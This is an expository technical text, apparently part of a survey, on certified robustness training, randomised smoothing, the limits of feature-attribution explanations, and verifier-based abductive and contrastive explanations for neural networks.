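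### Mixing attacks and bounds

Training with interval bounds alone prepares the network for a worst case that may be far worse than any real input can produce, which lowers its accuracy. The leading methods now combine bounds with adversarial attacks.

SABR, introduced in 2023, first runs PGD to find a damaging input. It then computes interval bounds over a small box around that input instead of over the whole perturbation set. MTL-IBP, from 2024, computes both estimates over the whole set and minimises

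α × loss from bounds + (1 − α) × loss under attack

The weight α on the bound can be small. On CIFAR-10, De Palma used α = 0.004 for perturbations of up to 2/255 and α = 0.5 for perturbations of up to 8/255. With α = 0.004, a verifier could prove the network robust on about 63% of the test images, compared with almost none for a network trained only on attacks.

These mixed losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. A complete verifier has to prove it after training. SABR and MTL-IBP therefore depend on branch and bound, whereas interval training produced a proof with little extra work.

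De Palma's own method, CC-Dist, adds a teacher, which is an attack-trained network of the same design. The student minimises a mixture of attack and bound, plus a penalty when the outputs of its last hidden layer differ from the teacher's. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, adding the teacher raised average accuracy on unaltered images from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy (the share of test images both classified correctly and proved robust) from 63.51% to 64.43%. The teacher was the network with 1.2% certified accuracy, so a network can be a useful teacher even when little of its own robustness can be proved.

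### Results on standard image collections

Each table cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, then certified accuracy, both in per cent. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and larger images than CIFAR-10. The retuned figures come from Kaulen and colleagues, who list up to two settings per method for comparison with earlier work. The table uses the setting with the higher certified accuracy. The CC-Dist and SortNet figures come from De Palma.

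| Method | Status | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training | History (2021) | 66.8 / 52.9 | 48.9 / 35.0 | 25.9 / 17.9 |
| SortNet | History (2022) | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 |
| SABR | History (2023) | 79.2 / 62.8 | 52.4 / 35.1 | 28.9 / 20.5 |
| MTL-IBP | History (2024) | 80.1 / 63.2 | 53.4 / 35.4 | 37.6 / 26.1 |
| Interval training, retuned | 2026 | 69.2 / 56.0 | 51.0 / 35.4 | 32.1 / 21.6 |
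| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 2026 | 76.3 / 60.9 | 52.5 / 34.4 | 30.8 / 22.2 |
| SABR, retuned | 2026 | 80.2 / 64.4 | 54.9 / 35.0 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 2026 | 79.9 / 64.5 | 54.2 / 35.3 | 39.8 / 30.7 |
| CC-Dist | 2026 | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |

At the smaller limits, certified accuracy has risen by about 12 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on TinyImageNet since 2021. At 8/255, it has risen only from 35.0% to 35.5% for ReLU networks. SortNet, which uses a different architecture built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1, reaches 40.4% at that limit.

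Some of the apparent progress came from better tuning. In *CTBENCH* (2024), Mao, Balauca and Vechev found that the claimed advantage of recent methods dropped significantly once older ones were set up as carefully. Kaulen and colleagues went further and tried 300 settings of each method on each benchmark. They argue that a single pair of numbers is a poor summary, because every method can trade accuracy on unaltered images against certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, one setting of SABR scores 42.1% on unaltered images and 27.4% certified accuracy, while another loses 1.5 points on the first measure and gains 1.4 on the second.

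All the 2026 figures are probably too high, because both Kaulen and colleagues and De Palma tuned their settings on the test images, as most of the field does. When Kaulen and colleagues instead tuned on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, the results were almost always worse, though training on fewer images may explain part of the drop.

They also question how much computing time certification takes. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced the total verification time for SABR at 2/255 from 1,585 to 227 hours, and the best trade-offs stayed the same. They would rather see training methods that make verification faster than longer time limits that prove robustness for a few more images.

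### Losses from logical specifications

Developers can turn other specifications into losses. DL2, which Marc Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2019, translates a logical formula into a number that is zero when the formula holds and positive when it doesn't. The comparison a ≤ b becomes max(0, a − b). "And" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication.

Suppose a car's braking command b must be at least 0.8 whenever its scaled speed s exceeds 0.5. This is the same as "s ≤ 0.5 or b ≥ 0.8", so the loss is

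max(0, s − 0.5) × max(0, 0.8 − b)

At s = 0.7 and b = 0.6, the loss is 0.04, and its gradient pushes b upwards. At s = 0.501 with the same b, the loss is only 0.0002, so training does very little to correct the violation, even though a verifier would still report it.

The rule covers every speed, so training must search for the speed with the largest loss, which DL2 does with a gradient attack. Training with this kind of logical loss is therefore a generalised form of adversarial training. It has the same weakness, because the attack gives only a lower bound on the largest loss, and a low value does not by itself prove that the network follows the rule.

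Vehicle, the specification language described earlier, can compile one specification into both a training loss and a verifier query. This helps developers avoid training for one property and verifying another, a mistake that Cordeiro and colleagues say researchers have found even for simple robustness. For example, a developer might train a network to keep the correct class ranked first, but then ask a verifier to prove that no output changes by more than δ.

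Logical losses should reduce the number of real violations, and a verifier can't prove a property that the network violates. It is much less clear that they make true properties easier to prove. De Palma's attack-trained networks suggest that they don't for image classifiers, because resistance to attack barely improved provability. For a small controller like ACAS Xu, verifiers can determine whether a property holds anyway, so removing violations may be enough. For larger networks, a developer could compute interval bounds on the logical loss itself, since sums, products and maxima have simple interval rules. That would give an upper bound on the worst violation, as certified training does. In 2019, Kohli and colleagues hoped to train networks on richer specifications, such as consistency with the laws of physics.

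### Randomised smoothing

Certified training depends on the size and type of a network's layers, whereas randomised smoothing needs only the network's predictions, so it works with any classifier. It makes many copies of the input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each number in every copy, and returns the class the network predicts most often.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, give the guarantee that Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and q the probability for the runner-up. The winner stays the same for every input within a distance

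R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. If the runner-up gets all the remaining votes, q is 1 − p and the formula becomes R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the input. The worst case is a flat boundary between the classes, with the attacker moving the input straight towards it. If the boundary is at distance d, the winning class gets a share p = Φ(d/σ) of the cloud, so d = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Moving the input by d puts the centre of the cloud on the boundary and ties the vote. If the winning class's region has any other shape but the same p, its share can't fall faster as the input moves.

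R is a straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), whereas the limits in the table apply to each pixel value separately. At a distance of 0.64, one pixel value can change by 64% of its full range if no other value changes. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 pixel values of an ordinary ImageNet picture, each can change by only 0.0016, less than half a brightness step.

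### The cost of the vote

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it by sampling. If the network classifies 900 of 1,000 noisy copies as "sloth", p could still be below 0.9, but it is at least about 0.867 at 99.9% confidence. Using that lower bound reduces the certified radius in the example from 0.64 to 0.56. Even if the network classifies all 1,000 copies as "sloth", the certified radius is only about 1.23. Raising it to 1.91 takes 100,000 copies, all classified as "sloth", and each copy requires a full run of the network.

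The result is also probabilistic. At 99.9% confidence, up to one certificate in a thousand may be wrong on average, even if the program has no bugs. The guarantee applies to the ideal vote over all possible noise, so a deployed system that samples fewer copies to save time may occasionally return a different class.

More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides detail, which makes the network less accurate and lowers p. Early users trained the classifier on noisy images. A newer approach first removes the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into pictures. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues combined an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier and certified 71% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5.

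The denoised picture differs slightly from the original, though. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the difference grows with σ because the diffusion model estimates the noise inaccurately. They therefore search for the noise that produces the most damaging denoised pictures and train the classifier on those pictures. They report higher certified accuracy than earlier methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

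Testing certified robustness takes so much computation that the evidence is limited. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) starts from an ImageNet classifier with 88.6% ordinary accuracy but tests certification on only 250 images, so a result near 50% has a standard error of about three points. With so few images, small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) claims to make certification nearly ten times faster by replacing most of the sampling with a formula that follows the noise through a linear approximation of the network near the input. On CIFAR-10, when distance is measured by adding up all the changes to the input, the reported certified accuracy at a radius of 3 rises from 29.2% to 81.0%. Caution is warranted because a certificate for the approximation covers the real network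 only if the approximation's error has a proven limit.

The deterministic methods do much worse on ImageNet. De Palma's CC-Dist networks, which work on images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, averaged 28.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 14.1% certified accuracy for changes of up to 1/255 per pixel value. Carlini's result uses a different limit on changes, so the two robustness results aren't directly comparable, but CC-Dist's accuracy on unaltered images is clearly lower.

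### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

The loss of accuracy is largest when the perturbation set is large. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, De Palma's attack-trained teacher classified 78.16% of unaltered images correctly, while its certified student classified only 55.13% correctly. The teacher was also more accurate under AutoAttack, at 41.62% compared with 36.80% for the student. The student's robustness could be proved for only about a third of inputs, and few developers would accept a network that misclassifies almost half of ordinary inputs in exchange for that.

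One explanation is that the task itself limits accuracy. The error rate of the best possible classifier, called the Bayes error, is above zero when identical inputs can belong to different classes. Requiring robustness can lower the limit on accuracy even when the Bayes error is zero. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct class changes at 0.5. A classifier could label every input correctly. But if ε is 0.05, inputs between 0.45 and 0.55 are too close to the boundary to be robust, so certified accuracy can't exceed 90%.

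Ruihan Zhang and Jun Sun applied this argument to image datasets in 2024 and estimated a ceiling of 67.49% for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The best results in the table at 2/255 are only about three percentage points lower, so if the estimate is right, further work on bounds and losses can improve them very little.

The estimated ceiling is open to doubt because it depends on an estimate of how real images are distributed, which nobody knows exactly. De Palma's attack-trained network also kept 73.26% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, well above the ceiling. This doesn't refute the estimate, since a stronger attack might lower the figure, but if the ceiling is right, AutoAttack must have missed many adversarial examples. In 2020 Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues measured the distance between CIFAR-10 images of different classes and found that even the closest pairs differ by about 0.21 in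 some pixel value, or 54 brightness steps. A classifier could therefore in principle be both accurate and robust at 8/255 on all of those images, though this doesn't show that training can find one that also works on new images.

Better architectures already narrow the gap. SortNet beats ReLU networks by about five points at radius 8/255, which shows that the plateau near 35% is caused by ReLU networks and their training, not by CIFAR-10. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at that radius. He also notes that extra generated training images improve SortNet further.

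Size may also help. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled up Lipschitz-based certification. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of separate layers usually gives a very loose bound for the whole network. *LipNeXt* avoids this with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so each such layer has a constant of exactly 1. Standard convolutions would break this property, so the paper replaces them with shifts that move part of the information to neighbouring positions.

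Most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million parameters and improved little when made larger. Hu and colleagues trained models with one to two billion parameters and report that accuracy kept improving with size. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a straight-line distance of 1 was up to eight percentage points higher than for earlier Lipschitz models. The certificates are deterministic, so they don't require a vote over random samples.

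Researchers also choose the perturbation set. A box of ±8/255 around each pixel value includes many noise patterns that no camera would produce, and training a network to resist them all makes it lose useful detail. A set built from plausible changes in lighting or camera position could exclude most of these patterns and so reduce accuracy less. But it would protect only against the changes in the set, and an attacker could use others.

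## Explanations without guarantees, and how robustness affects them

A proof of robustness doesn't explain a network's answer. Developers mostly explain answers with attribution methods, which score the input features. The common methods measure different things, so two of them can rank the same features differently and both be right.

### What the scores measure

Gradient saliency is the simplest method. If f(x) is the network's score for the class it chose, feature i gets the value ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score would change if that feature alone changed slightly. The gradient describes the network only very close to the input x. Suppose a lender's model outputs min(s, 1), where s is an applicant's savings in units of €10,000. For someone with €20,000, the gradient is zero because saving slightly more or less makes no difference, yet with no savings the output would be 0 instead of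 1.

Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input b to x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + t(x − b)) dt

With a baseline of zero savings, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second, so savings get a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1. The scores of all features add up to f(x) − f(b), so the method divides the change in output from the baseline among the features. The scores depend on the choice of baseline, and savings get a score of 0 again if b is €10,000.

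LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, imitates the network near x with a simpler model. It makes altered copies z of the input, for instance by greying out patches of a picture, and runs the network on each. It then looks for the simple model g, usually a short weighted sum, that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here π(z) gives more weight to copies close to x, and Ω(g) penalises complicated models. The weights in g are the explanation. They describe the simple rule that best fits the network's behaviour around x, and that rule depends on how the user makes the copies and what counts as close.

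Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. For a network with n features, let v(S) be the average output when the features in the set S keep their actual values and the others vary. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. In other words, it is the average change in v when feature i joins the features already fixed, over every order in which they could join. The scores add up to the difference between this output and the average output. With 30 features there are more than a billion sets, so the popular tool SHAP usually estimates the scores by sampling.

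*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) points out that LIME and integrated gradients give no mathematical guarantee about where the model's decision changes.

### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

For images, the scores form a picture called a saliency map, and people tend to trust a map that outlines the object. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random values block by block, starting at the output. If a map reflects what the network has learned, it should become unrecognizable.

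Randomizing the network's weights changed the gradient maps and those of GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through each ReLU, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random, as did its combination with GradCAM.

Integrated gradients fell in between. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of the network were randomised, although the correlation between the old and new signed scores dropped to about zero. The factor xᵢ − bᵢ in the formula helps explain this. On a handwritten digit with a black background and a black baseline, every background pixel gets a score of exactly zero whatever the weights are, so the digit's shape stays visible.

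Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of their training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. An edge detector, a simple filter that uses no network, produced pictures much like those from the methods that failed.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the test a necessary condition that even the most naive method should meet. Passing it shows that a map depends on the network, but the map may still be wrong.

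The failures may be partly due to the test pictures. When a picture contains a single object, its outline is a plausible map for almost any network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used pictures with several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. This evidence gives no reason to prefer either method, though the paper accepts that a map that doesn't depend on the network is useless for debugging it.

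### The same answer with a different explanation

A map can depend on the network and still be unstable. The two-ReLU network from the section on verifiers, f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), shows why. At the point (1, 0.99), both ReLUs are on, f is 2, and the gradient is (2, 0), so x2 appears not to matter. At (1, 1.01), the second ReLU is off and the gradient is (1, 1), so both features appear equally important, even though f has only risen to 2.01.

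Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for such changes with an attack similar to PGD. It maximises the difference between the old and new maps while keeping the predicted class the same. On ReLU networks the gradient of a gradient is zero almost everywhere, so they replaced ReLU with a smooth approximation during the search, then tested the resulting changes on the original network.

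The experiments used 512 ImageNet photographs, three methods (gradients, integrated gradients and the related DeepLIFT) and changes of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel value. Even random changes of that size left less than 30% overlap, on average, between the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels before and after. That figure overstates the effect, since 1,000 pixels are only about 2% of such a picture and random changes barely altered the overall shape of the maps. Deliberate attacks were far more effective. In one example, the classifier kept the correct answer, "trailer truck", while the highlighted region moved from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

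The cause is curvature. When the input moves by δ, the gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. In a linear model H is zero, so the map never changes. In a curved network with many inputs, small input changes that all push the same way can add up to a large change in the map, just as they do when an attacker changes the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues reasonably conclude that the fault lies in the network and not in the method, because the gradient correctly describes the network at both points. A doctor who used the map to choose a biopsy site would have the same problem either way.

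### Can Shapley scores mislead?

The dispute over Shapley scores is about how they are defined, so it would remain even if SHAP computed them exactly. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) illustrates it with a model that has two binary features.

| x1 | x2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The input to explain is (1, 1), with output 1. As long as x1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever x2 is. If x1 changes to 0, the output changes too. The critics call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the output, so x1 is relevant and x2 is not. The average output is 0.75 with nothing fixed, 1 with x1 fixed, 1.25 with x2 fixed and 1 with both fixed. The Shapley scores are therefore

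φ1 = ½(1 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1.25) = 0

φ2 = ½(1.25 − 0.75) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25

All the credit goes to the irrelevant feature and none to the relevant one. Létoffé and colleagues also give an example in which the output varies continuously with real-valued inputs, so the problem isn't confined to models with discontinuous outputs.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, measured how often an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one across all 65,534 non-constant Boolean functions of four variables. This happened for at least one input in 61.72% of the functions. It happened for about 10% of inputs across all the functions, and an irrelevant feature ranked first for fewer than 0.2% of inputs. Functions that networks learn from data may behave differently from this exhaustive set.

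Marques-Silva and Huang concluded in 2023 that Shapley values for explanation were "fundamentally flawed". *The Explanation Game* (2025) narrows the critics' diagnosis to the value function v, and *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) sets out properties that a better one should have, such as giving a feature a score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The critics' replacement sets v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the output and to 0 otherwise. In the example, x1 then scores 1 and x2 scores 0.

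Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, agree that the value function is the most important choice. Shapley's axioms, often cited to justify the scores, govern only how the values are divided. But one of their examples suggests that the division rule matters too. In it, a model computes x1 + x2 and ignores a third variable that has correlation ρ with x1. Shapley values assign the unused variable ρ²/4 of the output variance, or about 20% if ρ is 0.9. A rule that divides the variance in proportion to contributions assigns it zero. Statisticians have made a related criticism. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) notes that, with a common value function based on predictive power, a feature scores zero only if it is independent of the target and of every other feature.

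The score of 0 for x1 is correct as a measure of its average effect on the expected output. Learning that x1 is 1 raises the expected output by 0.25 if x2 is unknown and lowers it by 0.25 if x2 is known, so the average is zero. But most people who read "importance: 0" will conclude that changing x1 never affects the output, which is false. The critics' scores avoid this misreading but are less detailed, because they treat all changes of output as equal, however large.

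The choice of score can change which features rank highest. Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP with nuSHAP, their tool for the replacement scores, on 11 data sets. They measured agreement on the top five features from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). The average ranged from 0.84 on a flower data set with only four features to 0.0 on handwritten digits. But disagreement alone doesn't show which tool is right, and for complex models nuSHAP checks its guarantees only against a sample of inputs.

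Even within the usual approach, users must decide what it means for a feature to be absent. They could set it to zero, set it to its average, or replace it with values drawn from the data in one of several ways. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight such variants in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, and none was best on every standard measure. Variants that concentrated their scores on a few features were more sensitive to small changes in the input.

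### Why robust networks have cleaner maps

Adversarial training changes what these methods show. In 2018 Dimitris Tsipras, Aleksander Madry and colleagues reported that the gradients of ordinary image classifiers look like noise to people, while those of adversarially trained classifiers follow the edges and outlines of objects, even though these networks were not trained to produce readable maps.

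Part of the reason follows from the training objective. Let g be the gradient of the loss at x. If every pixel value can change by up to ε, the worst loss nearby is roughly

loss(x) + ε × (|g1| + |g2| + …)

Adversarial training therefore penalises the total size of the gradient. A pixel keeps a large gradient only if using that pixel lowers the ordinary loss by more than the penalty adds, so most of the faint speckle disappears from the map.

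However, the speckle may have reflected features that are predictive but not robust. For example, 10,000 features might each average +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. A single feature predicts the class barely better than a coin toss, but the average has noise of only 0.01, so its sign is right 99.87% of the time. An attacker who shifts each feature by 0.06 toward the other class, far less than its natural noise, reverses the average, and accuracy falls to 0.13%.

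In 2019 Andrew Ilyas, Madry and colleagues proposed that adversarial examples work mainly by exploiting features of this kind. They altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until a network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, nearly every new label was wrong. Yet a new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the new classes were chosen at random, and 43.7% when each class was always replaced by the next one on the list. Guessing would have scored 10%. In the second version, a network that learned from the visible objects would have given systematically wrong answers on the test, so the network must have learned from the invisible changes. The hypothesis also explains why one adversarial example often fools several networks, since they can all learn the same features from the same data.

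The published replies limit the claim without overturning it. Predictive patterns that people can't see do exist, but they don't account for every adversarial example. Gabriel Goh found that traces of robust features leak into the version with random classes, though not into the version with a fixed shift. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that fooled one network but did not transfer to others, and training on them taught a new network nothing useful about ordinary images, so some adversarial examples are just faults of a particular network. In 2023 Ang Li and colleagues reported that non-robust features lose much of their usefulness when networks learn in other ways, such as without labels.

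### Easier to explain, or only easier on the eye?

If an ordinary network relies on patterns people can't see, an accurate map of the pixels it uses should look like noise, and a tidy map would be misleading. A more readable map is an improvement only if the network uses the highlighted pixels. Harshay Shah, Prateek Jain and Praneeth Netrapalli tested this in 2021 by ranking the pixels of each image by gradient, keeping either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked ones, and training new networks on what remained. The highest-ranked pixels were fairly reliably the more informative ones when the gradients came from adversarially trained networks, but often not when they came from ordinary networks.

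The appearance of a gradient map proves little, because a developer can manipulate it. A classifier usually turns its class scores into probabilities with a function that depends only on the differences between the scores. Adding the same quantity c(x) to every score therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds the gradient of c to every map. Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret showed in 2021 that this can give the maps almost any form without changing the classifier's decisions.

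Robust networks seem easier to explain. Their saliency maps look better, they depend less on patterns people can't see, and their lower curvature should make the maps harder to manipulate. But a saliency map shows where the network is sensitive, not what it has recognised there. An explanation of the robust network also can't explain the decisions of the more accurate network that the developer gave up, or of one that is still in use elsewhere.

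### Advice that fails when the model changes

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the decision, such as "had your income been €2,000 higher, you would have got the loan". The usual method looks for the smallest change to x that produces the desired class. The search for an adversarial example is almost the same, and both results tend to lie just across the boundary between classes. When the lender retrains the model, the boundary moves, and an applicant who followed the advice may be refused again.

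Suppose a lender approves a loan if 0.5 × income − 0.3 × debt − 10 is at least zero, with income and debt in thousands of euros. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 20 scores −1 and would need an income of at least 32 to be approved. If retraining lowers the first weight from 0.5 to 0.49, the same applicant with an income of 32 scores −0.32 and is still rejected.

The lender can protect the advice by limiting how far retraining may move the weights. If each weight can change by at most 0.02, the worst case is 0.48 × income − 0.32 × 20 − 10, which is non-negative when income is at least about 34.2. The advice then holds for every model in that range, but the applicant needs €2,200 more income than under the original advice.

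Junqi Jiang, Francesco Leofante and colleagues extended this check to neural networks in 2023. They replace every weight with an interval and use an optimisation solver to test whether the counterfactual keeps its class for all weights in those intervals. This is the same problem a verifier solves, except that the weights vary instead of the input. The weakness is that the guarantee covers only weights within the assumed intervals. A network retrained from a new random start can have completely different weights and still behave much like the old one, and intervals wide enough to include both would rarely let the solver certify the counterfactual.

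Faisal Hamman and colleagues, also in 2023, therefore assumed instead that retraining may change the weights a lot but the outputs on realistic inputs only a little. They score a counterfactual by how high and how steady the network's output is on points sampled around it, and prove that advice with a high enough score stays valid with high probability. If the assumption holds, this method fits ordinary retraining better. Neither method covers a lender that changes its lending policy.

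### What people do with explanations

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, tested whether Shapley explanations improve decisions. Their 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, carried out 3,735 case reviews on four public data sets and one set of real transactions. Each case came with one of the eight Shapley variants or with no explanation, in random order, and participants didn't know which variant they saw. The screen layout was always the same, with a bar chart of the scores and short written reasons. Participants judged whether the case was risky and rated their own confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The statistical analysis allowed for differences between analysts and in case difficulty.

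No variant made the participants more accurate, although with only 37 people the study could have missed a small gain. Explanations consistently made participants more confident, which is a concern because a confident analyst has less reason to question a wrong prediction. Standard quality measures, such as how few features account for most of the score, poorly predicted which explanations people found clear or useful.

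Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found a similar problem in 2021 with explanations that were entirely correct, so the known faults of the scores may not fully explain it. In preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw the exact weights of its simple linear formula. People who saw a formula with two features could predict the model's output better, but they did not follow its advice more closely when that would have helped them. People who could see the weights were also worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

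## Explanations that come with a proof

Researchers in formal methods explain a decision with a set of features and prove a statement about that set, because attribution scores don't show which features are enough to guarantee a decision. The proof has to cover every input in a stated range, which for years limited this approach to very small networks.

### Why this decision, and why not another

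Let x be an input and A a set of its features. A is sufficient if holding those features fixed guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take:

for all x′ with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every i in A, class(x′) = class(x)

The set of all features is always sufficient, but it explains nothing. An abductive explanation, which answers the question "why this decision?", is a minimal sufficient set, meaning that the guarantee fails if any one feature is left out.

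A contrastive explanation answers "why not another decision?" It is a minimal set C of features that can change the decision while all the others stay fixed:

there is an x′ with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for every i outside C, and class(x′) ≠ class(x)

Suppose a lender approves a loan if the applicant has a steady job (x1) and also has savings (x2) or a guarantor (x3). As a formula, the rule is "x1 and (x2 or x3)". An applicant with all three, written (1, 1, 1), gets the loan. A job and savings are enough for approval with or without a guarantor, and a job and a guarantor are enough with or without savings. No single feature is enough, so the abductive explanations are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. The lender would refuse the applicant if they lost the job, or if they lost both the savings and the guarantor, but not if they lost only one of those two. The contrastive explanations are therefore {1} and {2, 3}.

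Either list determines the other, because the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa. A hitting set of several sets contains at least one member of each. To hit both {1} and {2, 3}, a set needs feature 1 and either 2 or 3, so the minimal hitting sets are {1, 2} and {1, 3}. To hit both of those, a set needs either feature 1 or both 2 and 3, which gives {1} and {2, 3} again.

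If a sufficient set shared no features with some contrastive explanation, changing the features in that explanation could alter the decision while the sufficient set stayed fixed, and the guarantee would be false. Conversely, if a set contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, no contrastive explanation consists only of free features, so changing the free features cannot alter the decision. The result goes back to Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of how to diagnose faults in a system.

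### From explanations to adversarial examples

These definitions are very demanding for images because the free pixels can take any value. In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) therefore considered only inputs within distance ε of x. They added the condition ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε to both formulas and proved that the hitting-set result still holds.

The restriction can shorten an explanation considerably. In their example, a classifier with three numerical features answers 1 if x1 lies between 0 and 2 and 4·x1 is at least x2 + x3. At (1, 1, 1) the answer is 1. Over all inputs, the only abductive explanation contains all three features, since a large enough x2 or x3 can change the answer by itself. If the changes to the three features add up to at most 1, fixing x1 is enough, because 4·x1 stays at 4 and x2 + x3 can't exceed 3.

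Within distance ε, contrastive explanations and adversarial examples are closely related. The set of features in which an adversarial example differs from x contains a contrastive explanation, because changing those features is enough to change the decision. Conversely, every contrastive explanation comes with an adversarial example that changes only the features in it.

A set A is therefore sufficient exactly when the network is robust with the features in A fixed. To check this with a robustness verifier, the user only has to set the lower and upper limits of each fixed feature to its original value. This method works with any model that a robustness verifier can handle, whereas earlier methods needed a special logical encoding for each kind of model.

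### The deletion algorithm

The simplest algorithm for finding an abductive explanation starts with every feature fixed. It goes through the features one by one, freeing each and using the verifier to check whether the decision can now change. If the verifier proves that it can't, the feature stays free. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the algorithm fixes the feature again. After one pass, the features that are still fixed form an abductive explanation.

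One pass is enough because freeing more features only adds inputs to check. If freeing a feature early in the pass allowed a counterexample, freeing it at the end, when more features are free, would allow the same one.

The network with two ReLUs from the section on verifiers, f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), is a small example. It assigns (1, 0) to the positive class because f = 2 exceeds 0.5. Suppose each coordinate can move by up to 1. The program first frees x2 and keeps x1 at 1. As x2 moves between −1 and 1, one ReLU gains what the other loses, so f stays at 2 and x2 can remain free. The program then frees x1 too, and the verifier finds the counterexample (0, 0), where f is 0. So x1 must stay fixed, and the explanation is {x1}. Fixing only x2 at 0 would not guarantee the class, because f still falls to 0 when x1 does.

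A reversed version of the algorithm finds contrastive explanations. It starts with every feature free and fixes them one at a time, keeping each one fixed only if an adversarial example still exists.

Both versions assume that the verifier always gives an answer, but it may run out of time. Huang and Marques-Silva then treat the feature as if the verifier had found a counterexample and keep it fixed. The final set is still sufficient, but it may contain unnecessary features. A verifier that wrongly reports a proof does more harm, because the program may then free a feature that matters.

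### From twenty ReLUs to two hundred thousand

Before 2023, methods of this kind could explain networks with about 20 ReLUs. Huang and Marques-Silva used the verifier Marabou to explain decisions by the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. An explanation took one query for each of the five inputs, and each query could run for up to 80 minutes. An image has hundreds or thousands of inputs, so explaining its classification this way would take that many queries.

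Also in 2023, Min Wu and colleagues applied the deletion approach to images in a tool called VeriX, which also uses Marabou. Its successor, VeriX+, saves queries by trying to free many pixels at once. If the verifier can't prove that the whole batch is safe to free, the tool splits the batch in half and tries again. Both tools first sort the pixels from least to most likely to matter, because the order affects the size of the explanation.

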